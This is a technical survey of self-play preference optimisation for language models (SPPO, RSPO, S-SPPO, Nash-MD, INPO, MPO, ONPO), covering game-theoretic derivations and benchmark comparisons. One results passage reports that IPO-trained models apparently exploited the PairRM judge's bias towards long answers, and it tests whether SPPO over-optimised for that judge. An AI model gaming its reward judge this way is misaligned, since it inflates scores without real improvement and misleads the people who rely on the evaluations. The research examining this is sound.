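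Preferences can also violate the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that A beats C 78% of the time. If A beats C 90% of the time instead, no set of scores fits all three figures, even though A is clearly best and C is clearly worst.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, use a result from game theory to split any such set of preferences into two parts:

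$$\log\frac{P(y\succ y')}{1-P(y\succ y')}=\big[f(y)-f(y')\big]+c(y,y')$$

The part in brackets is an ordinary ranking, and $c$ is the remainder, a pure cycle with no overall winner. In the 60%, 70% and 90% example, the ranking puts A ahead of B by 0.72 in log-odds, B ahead of C by 1.16 and A ahead of C by 1.88. The cycle, in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, has a strength of 0.31, which is too weak to reverse any of the three preferences.

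It is less clear how much this matters for real judges. A preference model with both parts, built on Gemma-2B, beat the simpler models by 1.23% on RewardBench 2, a test of how well models pick the better answer. This modest gain suggests that a ranking captures most of what the benchmark measures.

### From multiplicative weights to a squared loss

SPPO approaches the equilibrium with multiplicative weights, a method that Freund and Schapire analysed for repeated games in 1999. In each round, every option's probability grows or shrinks according to how well it did against the current opponent. Here the opponent is the policy itself:

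$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how strongly the win rates change the policy, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The same formula gives the best policy under RLHF, with the win rate as the reward, the previous round's model as the reference and $\beta=1/\eta$.

Suppose the policy chooses among the three answers with pairwise win rates of 60%, 70% and 90%, writing A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. A's win rate against this policy is $0.5\times0.5+0.3\times0.6+0.2\times0.9=0.61$.

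| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the update | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Win rate against the policy | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Probability after, $\eta=1$ | 0.553 | 0.294 | 0.153 |

B usually beats C, but its overall win rate is 49% because it is compared with A more often than with C. The update makes A even more common, which lowers B's win rate to 47.5%. A beats both other answers, so the equilibrium is to write A every time, and repeated updates move the policy there.

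With real answers nobody can compute $Z(x)$, for the same reason as in the derivation of DPO. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}=\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\log Z(x)$$

DPO would subtract this equation for one answer from the same equation for another, so that $Z(x)$ cancels. REBEL, a method from the same year, does this with win rates. Wu and colleagues instead keep one equation per answer and fit the left side to the right by least squares. They estimate the win rate from $K$ sampled answers and replace $\log Z(x)$ with the constant $\eta/2$, which gives

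$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}}=\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\Big(\hat P(y)-\frac12\Big)\right)^2,\qquad \hat P(y_i)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(y_i\succ y_k\mid x)$$

An answer's probability should rise if it wins more than half its comparisons, fall if it wins fewer than half, and stay the same if it wins exactly half.

Each round of the published experiments goes as follows:

1. Sample five answers to each prompt from the current model.
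2. Have the judge compare the answers with one another, and average the results to get each answer's win rate.
3. Keep the answers with the highest and lowest average scores from the judge.
4. Train on both with the squared loss. The new model writes the answers for the next round.

The judge was PairRM, a model with only 0.4 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons. It takes two answers and outputs how strongly it prefers one to the other, so its preferences can form cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If every pair is compared, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

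### What the loss asks of the winner

Wu and colleagues fit each answer separately mainly to avoid a weakness already seen in SPIN's loss, which controls only the gap between the two answers. Let $a$ and $b$ be the log-ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_t)$ of the winner and the loser, each divided by $\eta$. If there are only these two answers and the judge's verdict counts as certain, the losses are

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(a-b),\qquad \ell_{\text{IPO}}=(a-b-1)^2,\qquad \ell_{\text{SPPO}}=\big(a-\tfrac12\big)^2+\big(b+\tfrac12\big)^2$$

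| Winner, $a$ | Loser, $b$ | DPO | IPO | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.127 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.127 | 1 | 8.5 |

In the last row, both answers have become less probable, including the one the judge preferred. DPO and IPO give this outcome the same loss as the row above, where the winner gained probability, while SPPO gives it a far higher loss. On the next step, DPO would raise the winner's probability, but with only 12% of the maximum weight. IPO would lower it further, since the gap of 2 is already above its target of 1. SPPO would raise the probability of both answers.

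Wu and colleagues cite earlier evidence of a milder version of the problem, in which DPO lowered the losing answer's probability but barely changed the winning answer's.

Apart from its extra penalty, SPIF uses almost the same loss as SPPO, because its published settings give the same scaling and the same targets of ½ and −½. Li and colleagues therefore place the two methods in the same family, with the $\chi^2$ divergence as the measure of distance.

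### Where the experiments depart from the theorem

Wu and colleagues prove that SPPO approaches the Nash equilibrium, but not for the procedure they ran. The theorem assumes that every update is exact and applies to the average of the policies from all $T$ rounds. To use that average, a developer would save every round's model and pick one at random for each prompt. If $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the best possible opponent's advantage over this mixture also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

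The experiments ran for three rounds and kept only the last model. When preferences form a cycle, the successive models can keep circling the equilibrium even while their average approaches it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own convergence result has the same gap between the average and the last model.

The step size was also very different, at $\eta=1{,}000$. The proof puts a lower limit on the mixture's win rate against its toughest opponent, equal to

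$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta}}{2\eta}$$

minus a term that depends on how far that opponent is from the starting model. For small $\eta$ the fraction is close to one half, as it should be. For $\eta=1{,}000$ it is 1/2,000, so the proof guarantees at most one win in 2,000 comparisons.

A third difference is the constant that replaces $\log Z$. The average win rate of a policy's answers against the policy itself is exactly one half. Jensen's inequality, by which the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, then gives

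$$\log Z(x)=\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)}\big]\;\ge\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)\big]=\frac{\eta}{2}$$

The two sides are equal only if every answer has the same win rate. Otherwise the constant is too low and every answer's target is too high. In the example, the error is tiny with $\eta=1$, since $\log Z$ is 0.509 and the constant is 0.5. With $\eta=1{,}000$, $\log Z$ is about 609 and the constant is 500.

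| Change in log-probability, $\eta=1{,}000$ | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact update | +0.69 | −119 | −369 |
| SPPO's target | +110 | −10 | −260 |

The exact update raises A's probability from one half to almost one. SPPO's target would raise it far above one, which is impossible.

Wu and colleagues replace $\log Z$ with the constant $\eta/2$, the value it would approach as the number of answers grows if every verdict were a coin flip. If the judge instead ranked all answers in a strict order, $\log Z$ would be about $0.54\eta$ for $\eta=1$ and close to $\eta$ for $\eta=1{,}000$. They choose $\eta/2$ partly because inconsistent human preferences motivated the method, and they suggest tuning the constant as an alternative.

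They also argue that the constant need not be exact, because it works like the baseline in policy-gradient reinforcement learning, where subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can make it less noisy. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) keep the same constant in *RSPO* for a similar reason, and add that estimating an average from a small batch would introduce its own errors. But the argument assumes that answers are sampled at random from the model as it trains. SPPO trains on the best and worst of five answers, all generated at the start of the round, so the argument holds only approximately.

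The large $\eta$ also sets very large targets for changes in probability. An answer that is certain to beat the other four has an estimated win rate of 90%, because it ties with itself, so its log-probability should rise by 400. The models' answers averaged about 2,000 characters. If that is 500 tokens, each token would have to become 2.2 times as probable on average. Training presumably stops far short of this, since it makes one pass over 20,000 prompts in batches of 64, or about 310 updates at a low learning rate.

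As long as the log-ratios are small compared with the targets, the gradient for an answer is close to

$$-2\eta\Big(\hat P(y)-\frac12\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

This pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, much as DPO does at the start of training. The extra pull on a falling winner becomes strong only after its log-probability has dropped by hundreds. The last row of the loss table, with $a=-1$, would mean a drop of 1,000. The protection that the loss offers in theory was therefore probably weak in the training runs, and the benchmark results cannot show whether the winners became more probable.

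### Results on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B

Wu and colleagues started from two models that already followed instructions, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, without its answers, and used a third of them in each round. They chose settings based on PairRM's judgments on a separate set of prompts. For comparison, they also trained Mistral with DPO and IPO, changing only the loss, and tested a model that the company Snorkel had trained with three rounds of DPO, using the same Mistral starting model, prompts and judge.

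| Mistral-7B | LC win rate | Plain win rate | Length, characters | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | Leaderboard average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.11% | 14.72% | 1,676 | 7.51 | 12.6 | 65.74 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79% | 23.51% | 1,855 | 7.21 | 18.7 | 66.67 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89% | 27.62% | 2,019 | 7.49 | 20.4 | 66.75 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53% | 31.02% | 2,163 | 7.59 | 23.3 | 66.40 |
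| DPO, round 1 | 23.81% | 20.44% | 1,723 | 7.02 | – | 65.62 |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.30% | 23.39% | 2,189 | 7.09 | – | 64.52 |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.06% | 22.47% | 2,760 | – | – | 64.72 |
| Snorkel's DPO | 26.39% | 30.22% | 2,736 | 7.58 | 20.7 | 66.31 |

SPPO's LC win rate rose in every round, while the researchers' own DPO and IPO runs ended with lower LC win rates than they had after the first round. Llama-3-8B, trained with a judge a twentieth of its size, improved even more, from 22.92% to 31.73%, 35.15% and 38.77% over three rounds, and its answers became only about 9% longer.

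How much of SPPO's gain can be attributed to its new loss depends on which DPO run is used for comparison. SPPO's final LC win rate is six points higher than that of Wu and colleagues' DPO run but only two points higher than Snorkel's. Snorkel's model is also within 0.8 points of SPPO on the plain win rate, 0.01 on MT-Bench and 0.1 on the leaderboard. With 805 instructions, a plain win rate near 30% has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. SPPO's clearest advantages over Snorkel are its Arena-Hard score and its shorter answers.

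Results on the other benchmarks are less consistent than on AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench, Mistral dropped from 7.51 to 7.21 after the first round and finished slightly above its starting score only after the third. Wu and colleagues say they are not certain why. Mistral's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the same six tests as in the SPIN experiments, fell in the third round, mostly because its GSM8K score went from 44.35 to 42.68. DPO did much worse on GSM8K, falling from 41.93 to 32.30. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning a judge's preferences can weaken some of a model's other abilities. Llama's average rose in every round, from 68.37 to 70.29 overall, though more than half of that gain came from TruthfulQA.

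In one published example, the prompt contains a scene from a television comedy and asks for a number that describes how two characters are related. The starting model named a relationship but gave no number, and the models from the first two rounds of training gave no number either. The third-round model gave the correct number, 2 for parent and child, at the end of a much longer answer in which it also described one of the two as an unrelated outsider.

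PairRM is biased towards long answers, and IPO seems to have exploited this. In the last round, PairRM ranked IPO's answers above SPPO's, while GPT-4 ranked SPPO's higher. To check whether SPPO had also over-optimised for PairRM, Wu and colleagues had each model write 16 answers and used PairRM to pick one. This raised the LC win rate by 5.3 points for the starting model and 3.6 points for the third-round model. PairRM's choices therefore remained useful, but the smaller gain is also consistent with the model having already learned part of what it could from PairRM.

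Estimating the win rates more accurately made little difference. When Wu and colleagues estimated them from only the best and worst answers instead of all five, the final LC win rate was 28.26% instead of 28.53%, and the answers were about 200 characters shorter. Using two answers lowers the highest possible estimate from 90% to 75%, so the targets may also have been smaller.

These results do not show whether handling cycles helped, since Wu and colleagues don't report how often PairRM's verdicts formed cycles. Huang and colleagues test this more directly with DSPPO, a later variant that starts with the ranking part of the preferences and gradually adds the cyclic part. It reached an LC win rate of 44.75% and beat SPPO with either a Bradley-Terry judge or Zhang and colleagues' vector model. But that comparison changes both the judge and the training schedule.

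### Keeping SPPO close to the original model

SPPO measures each update against the previous round's model and doesn't tie the policy to the model it started from. Small changes can add up over the rounds and may lead the policy to answers that a small judge such as PairRM ranks inaccurately. Tang and colleagues, including two of SPPO's authors, ran the method on Mistral for nine rounds, and the third-round model scored highest, at 29.17%.

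Their method, RSPO, adds a penalty for distance from the original model $\mu$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RSPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}}+\lambda R(\pi,\mu)$$

$R$ can be any of several measures of distance. The usual RLHF penalty is the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$, which penalizes the policy for writing answers that are improbable under the original model. The forward version, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$, penalizes it for giving low probability to answers that the original model would give. On Mistral, a stronger forward penalty made answers shorter, while the reverse penalty raised the win rate more.

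With both penalties, Mistral's LC win rate after three rounds was 35.44%, compared with 28.53% for SPPO. The reverse penalty alone gave 34.21%, and a $\chi^2$ penalty gave only 29.97%. In the first round, the combined penalty did slightly worse than no penalty, at 23.16% against 24.79%. The benefit came in later rounds, as one would expect if the penalty limits accumulated drift. Llama-3-8B gained almost five points from the reverse penalty, and Gemma-2-2B gained just over one. Tang and colleagues tuned the type and strength of the penalty for each model but ran SPPO with its default settings, which probably favours RSPO.

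The penalty also made the answers more varied. Tang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured how much their wording overlapped. The overlap score rose slightly during SPPO, from 0.751 to 0.758, and fell to 0.691 with the reverse penalty. Without a penalty, the model isn't rewarded for keeping several equally good answers, since always giving the same one wins as often as varying between them.

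Replacing PairRM with an 8-billion-parameter version of Zhang and colleagues' preference model raised RSPO's score by only 0.44 points. At least in this set-up, staying close to the original model mattered more than using a larger preference model.

### S-SPPO: weaker targets for near-identical answers

SPPO treats the judge's estimated win rates as accurate. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *S-SPPO* that PairRM often strongly favors one of two answers that mean practically the same thing. With $\eta=1{,}000$, two paraphrases with estimated win rates of 90% and 10% get targets of +400 and −400, as if one were far better than the other. To fit these targets, the model has to treat the paraphrases differently, so it may learn a quirk of wording or of the judge.

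S-SPPO makes two changes. The first, supervision calibration, shrinks the win rate towards one half when the two answers are similar. A small separate model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and the similarity $S$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with negative values set to zero. The calibrated win rate is

$$\hat P_c(y)=\frac12+(1-S)\Big(\hat P(y)-\frac12\Big)$$

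For a pair with $S=0.95$, a win rate of 90% falls to 52%, which lowers the target from 400 to 20. With $S=0.3$, the same win rate falls only to 78%.

The second change, representation calibration, addresses Chen and colleagues' worry that with many targets close to zero, the policy might stop distinguishing between different answers. It adds $\lambda\,h(y_w)^\top h(y_l)$ to the loss, where $h$ is the policy's final hidden state for an answer, scaled to length one. Minimising this term pushes the representations of the winner and the loser apart.

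The first change treats both answers in a pair alike, so their calibrated win rates against each other still add up to one. SPPO's theorem therefore also applies, with the same limitations, to a game with the calibrated preferences. The second change can move the equilibrium, but Chen and colleagues prove that no opponent can then win more than $\tfrac12+2\lambda M$ of comparisons, where $M$ is the largest size of the added term. With vectors of length one, $M$ can be as large as 1, and they used $\lambda=1$, so this limit can be as high as 250%, although no win rate can exceed 100%.

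They repeated SPPO's experiments with the same starting models, prompts and judge. The table gives LC win rates with the GPT-4 evaluator that Wu and colleagues used.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 17.11% | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% |
| Mistral-7B, S-SPPO | 17.11% | 24.28% | 28.22% | 30.84% |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 22.92% | 31.73% | 35.15% | 38.77% |
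| Llama-3-8B, S-SPPO | 22.92% | 31.33% | 37.07% | 40.95% |

S-SPPO was slightly behind after one round and about two points ahead after three. The paper's headline figures for Llama, a plain win rate of 52.19% and an LC win rate of 47.46%, come from a different evaluator, GPT-4 Turbo, which scores all these models higher. Under that evaluator, SPPO scored 46.84% and 44.79%, and the starting model scored 28.52% and 28.31%.

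The evidence that SPPO is unstable is thin. Chen and colleagues describe a severe collapse of Llama on Arena-Hard, but its score only fell from 31.0 to 30.1 to 29.8 over the three rounds. Its MT-Bench score fell from 8.01 to 7.93. S-SPPO rose on both, to 31.5 and 8.22. These changes fit their explanation, but SPPO's drops are small and the LC win rate improved throughout.

With the GPT-4 Turbo evaluator, Llama scored 46.16% with supervision calibration alone and 45.20% with representation calibration alone. Tests with three different similarity models gave between 46.9% and 47.7%. None of these tests varied $\eta$. Two answers to the same prompt usually have something in common, so supervision calibration shrinks most targets somewhat, and a smaller $\eta$ might have had part of the same effect.

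Similarity of meaning is a poor guide in mathematics or code, where one character can decide whether an answer is right. The similarity model may give a high score to two solutions that differ by a minus sign. Calibration then weakens a useful signal, but it never reverses which answer the judge prefers. S-SPPO did not lower scores on GSM8K, where it reached 44.2% with Mistral and 78.9% with Llama, compared with 44.0% and 78.2% for SPPO. A round took about 66 minutes with either method on eight H100 processors, while peak training memory rose from 67.0 gigabytes with SPPO to 72.8 with S-SPPO.

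RSPO's gains over SPPO were larger, at 6.9 points on Mistral and 4.9 on Llama. RSPO limits the slow drift away from the original model, while the other remedy addresses the judge's overconfidence about individual pairs, so the two might work well together.

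## Nash-MD, INPO and MPO: convergence when preferences form a cycle

SPPO's convergence proof covers the average of the policies from all rounds, but developers usually deploy only the last one. When preferences form a cycle, the last policy can be very different from the average. Nash-MD, INPO and MPO change the update so that, at least in theory, the last policy approaches an equilibrium.

### A cycle, step by step

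Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and, as in rock-paper-scissors, B always beats A, C always beats B and A always beats C. The Nash equilibrium policy chooses each answer a third of the time. If the starting policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then against it A wins 45% of its comparisons, B 65% and C 40%. One exact multiplicative-weights update with $\eta=1$, the update that SPPO approximates, changes the probabilities to 0.473, 0.347 and 0.180. The table continues these updates and also shows the average of all policies so far.

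| Step | Latest policy: A, B, C | Average policy: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.473, 0.347, 0.180 | 0.487, 0.323, 0.190 |
| 5 | 0.277, 0.540, 0.183 | 0.399, 0.423, 0.177 |
| 10 | 0.129, 0.454, 0.417 | 0.295, 0.471, 0.234 |
| 15 | 0.207, 0.161, 0.631 | 0.252, 0.407, 0.341 |
| 20 | 0.570, 0.090, 0.340 | 0.290, 0.334, 0.376 |
| 25 | 0.658, 0.257, 0.085 | 0.364, 0.302, 0.335 |
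| 30 | 0.239, 0.695, 0.066 | 0.372, 0.337, 0.291 |

The policy favours B, then C, then A, then B again, and the swings grow. From step 20 to step 30, the average probability of each answer stays within 0.05 of one third. It approaches one third slowly because the step size is fixed, which it is not in SPPO's theorem.

The latest policy never converges. The three win rates always add up to 1.5, so an update multiplies the product of the three probabilities by $e^{1.5\eta}/Z^3$. By the same inequality that made SPPO's constant too low, $Z$ is at least $e^{\eta/2}$, with equality only when all three win rates are the same. The product therefore shrinks at every step, but it would have to grow for the probabilities to approach one third each.

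The policy from step 30 loses 73% of comparisons to an opponent that always writes C. Against the average policy, the best opponent wins only 54%. But using the average policy requires storing all 31 models, which is impractical with large language models.

### Nash-MD: an opponent closer to the reference model

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, solve the problem by changing the game. Both players now pay a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a policy $\pi$ facing $\pi'$ receives

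$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This regularised game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{P(y\succ\pi^*\mid x)}{\beta}\Big)$$

How close it comes to the equilibrium of the original game depends on $\beta$. The results below are for the example, with the starting policy as the reference model.

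| Penalty | Equilibrium: A, B, C | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta=1$ | 0.465, 0.346, 0.189 | 64% |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 0.326, 0.386, 0.288 | 53% |
| $\beta=0.01$ | 0.331, 0.339, 0.330 | 50% |

Nash-MD, short for Nash mirror descent, reaches the regularised equilibrium in two steps per update. It first mixes the current policy with the reference model by taking a weighted average of their log-probabilities:

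$$\pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\eta\beta}$$

Then it applies the multiplicative-weights update to this mixture, with the mixture as the opponent:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t^{\text{mix}}\mid x)\big)$$

The mixing counteracts the outward spiral. Close to one third each, a plain update with $\eta=1$ increases the distance from the equilibrium by about 4%. With $\beta=0.1$, mixing first removes a tenth of the distance, so a full Nash-MD update reduces it by about 6%. Munos and colleagues prove that if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the policy after $T$ updates satisfies

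$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_T)\le\frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}$$

This is last-iterate convergence, meaning that the latest policy approaches the equilibrium and nobody has to store the earlier ones.

Nobody can sample from the exact mixture with real text, because normalising it requires a sum over all possible answers. The practical version mixes the two models' predictions one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution. It also replaces the exact update with policy-gradient reinforcement learning and treats the weight on the reference model as a separate setting, $m$. At $m=0$ the policy plays against itself, and at $m=1$ it plays against the reference model.

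Munos and colleagues tested several values on summarisation and used PaLM 2 Large to compare the results. The table shows win rates against a model trained with RLHF.

| Weight on the reference model, $m$ | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against RLHF | 48.9% | 59.8% | 51.9% | 56.1% | 50.1% | 28.4% | 14.8% |

Playing only against the reference model clearly works badly, probably because that opponent soon becomes too easy to beat. The benefit of a small $m$ is less certain, since the win rate drops eight points between $m = 0.125$ and $m = 0.25$ and then rises again. Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all their game-based methods, and they warn that the comparison with RLHF isn't meant to show which method is better.

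They also tried a variant whose opponent used a running average of the policy's past parameters. The averaged model beat the latest model in 66% of comparisons when the average moved slowly, but in 48% when it moved faster. The first result could be a sign of cycling, though averaging parameters also smooths out ordinary training noise.

### Online IPO finds the same equilibrium

IPO was designed as an offline method, and its loss is not formulated as a game. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that IPO solves the regularised game when the current policy generates the answers.

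If a fixed model $\mu$ writes both answers in every pair, the policy that minimises the IPO loss is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(P(y\succ\mu)/\beta)$, which is the best response to $\mu$ under the KL penalty. In online IPO, the current policy replaces $\mu$, so training can converge only to a policy that is the best response to itself. This is the equilibrium condition above. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that, on average, each gradient step of online IPO points in the same direction as a step of self-play in the regularised game, which is Nash-MD with $m=0$.

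Online DPO generally lacks this property. With only two possible answers, its resting point matches the game's equilibrium only if the judge is indifferent between them. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best policy under RLHF is a resting point of online DPO and the optimum of offline DPO.

IPO-MD draws both answers from Nash-MD's mixture of the policy and the reference model. It has the same fixed point as Nash-MD for the same $m$, but it updates the policy on both answers in each pair, while Nash-MD updates it only on the answer the policy itself generated.

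Calandriello and colleagues compared the methods on news summaries, using a 770-million-parameter policy, a 3-billion-parameter preference model and PaLM 2 as the evaluator. Online IPO won 61% of comparisons with online DPO, 62% with Nash-MD and 79% with RLHF-style reinforcement learning. It won 51.5% against IPO-MD, a lead within the variation between training runs. Nash-MD is designed to find the equilibrium and online DPO is not, but Nash-MD won only 48% of the comparisons between them. Online IPO's lead over reinforcement learning is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the other methods' checkpoints by how well they did against the reinforcement-learning model.

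### INPO: single verdicts in place of win rates

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) works in rounds, like SPPO, and adds the regularised game's penalty. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, start from the update

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\eta\beta}\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)\big)$$

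This update differs from Nash-MD only in its opponent, which is the current policy instead of the mixture, so ordinary sampling from the model is enough. With $\beta=0$, it is the update that SPPO approximates.

SPPO has to estimate each answer's win rate from several comparisons, but INPO doesn't. Let $h$ be the change in the log-ratio between winner and loser, measured from the mixture:

$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\eta\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}-(1-\eta\beta)\log\frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)}$$

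Under the exact update, $h$ equals $\eta$ times the difference between the two answers' win rates. INPO instead gives every pair the same target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{INPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2$$

A narrow win and an easy one get the same target, but the errors cancel on average. Both answers are random samples from $\pi_t$, so each serves as a randomly drawn opponent for the other. An answer with a 70% win rate is therefore the winner in 70% of its pairs and the loser in the rest. Averaged over many pairs, the loss has the same minimum as one that uses the true win rates.

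The experiments don't quite satisfy that condition. For every prompt, the model writes eight answers and a knockout tournament finds the best and the worst, so these two are no longer random samples. The tournament takes 11 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 28.

Zhang and colleagues started from an SFT version of Llama-3-8B and ran three rounds with two judges of similar size: a Bradley-Terry reward model and a preference model that compares two answers directly.

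| Method | Judge | LC win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 16.0% | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8 | 8.43 |

In the two rows where a reward model is the judge, preferences can't form a cycle, yet INPO still beat iterative DPO by 9.3 points. With the preference model as judge, it led by 14.1 points. So about two thirds of INPO's advantage on this benchmark appears even when cycles are impossible. The rest may come from cycles, a more accurate judge or chance.

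The penalty, on which the proof of last-iterate convergence depends, also contributed little. Removing it lowered the LC win rate from 42.6% to 41.6% with the preference model and from 37.6% to 35.4% with the reward model.

### MPO: move the reference model toward the equilibrium

In Nash-MD and INPO, a strong penalty makes the last policy converge quickly, but to an equilibrium further from that of the original game. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces MPO, which avoids this trade-off by solving a series of regularised games. Once the policy has reached the equilibrium of one game, it becomes the reference model for the next. The method is called "magnetic" because the reference model attracts the policy.

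In the example with $\beta=0.1$, the first equilibrium is 0.326, 0.386 and 0.288. Using that policy as the new reference model gives a second equilibrium of 0.315, 0.346 and 0.338, and repeating the step gives a third of 0.330, 0.331 and 0.339. Each change of reference model cuts the distance from equal probabilities by roughly two thirds. Wang and colleagues prove that these equilibria converge to the original game's equilibrium, and that within each game the policy's distance from that game's equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step.

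Their implementation, however, replaces the opponent and the reference model at the same time and keeps both fixed in between. If a round of training reaches its optimum, the result is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the round. This is the plain multiplicative-weights update with $\eta=1/\beta$, which spirals outwards in the example. Stopping the round early only makes the step smaller. To match the theory, the opponent would have to change along with the policy while the reference model stayed fixed.

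The experiments show that repeated rounds help, but they don't test convergence. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for safety, and GPT-4o preferred its answers to the SFT model's 52%, 70% and 80% of the time after one, two and three rounds. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play gave a rate of 30%, with ties in more than half the comparisons. Keeping the reference model fixed also gave worse results, as the theory predicts. But updating the reference model lets the policy move further from where it started, which could explain the difference without any cycles. On a broader set of tests, four rounds raised Llama-3-8B's average score only from 33.2 to 34.0.

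RSPO, the version of SPPO with an added penalty, has a last-iterate convergence theorem based on the same magnetic method. Tang and colleagues extend the result from the usual reverse KL penalty to other measures of distance, with the original model as a fixed reference. Like Nash-MD, RSPO therefore converges to the equilibrium of a regularised game. The theorem assumes that answers come from the policy as it trains and requires a step size no larger than the penalty's strength. At SPPO's usual step size of 1,000, the penalty's strength would have to be at least 1,000, which would hold the policy almost exactly at the reference model.

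### Optimistic updates

A plain update reacts to the opponent as it was in the last round. In a cycle, the opponent has already moved on, so the policy keeps overshooting. Optimistic methods try to anticipate the movement. Writing $w_t(y)$ for an answer's win rate against $\pi_t$, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(2\eta\,w_t(y)-\eta\,w_{t-1}(y)\big)$$

If an answer's win rate has just fallen, the optimistic update extrapolates the decline and raises the answer's probability by less. In the rock-paper-scissors example, once the policy is close to playing each move one third of the time, every optimistic update with $\eta=1$ reduces the remaining distance by about 5%, without a reference model.

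Optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO) applies this to language models. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which several of INPO's developers co-wrote, proves a bound for the average policy. That policy's duality gap, which measures how far it is from the equilibrium, is at most $4\sqrt{D}/T$, compared with $4\sqrt{D}/\sqrt{T}$ for plain updates. Here $D$ is the largest KL divergence between any policy and the starting model. The algorithm outputs the last policy, which the bound doesn't cover.

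| LC win rate | Iterative DPO | SPPO | INPO | ONPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 28.3% | 38.5% | 44.2% | 48.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 32.0% | 33.1% | 35.3% | 42.8% |

ONPO leads clearly on this measure, although INPO was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard with Llama, at 37.0 against 36.4. ONPO also trains two policies per round instead of one. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because SPPO, a baseline, scored 32.8% in the INPO paper and 38.5% here, apparently from the same SFT model. That difference is larger than ONPO's lead over INPO on Llama.

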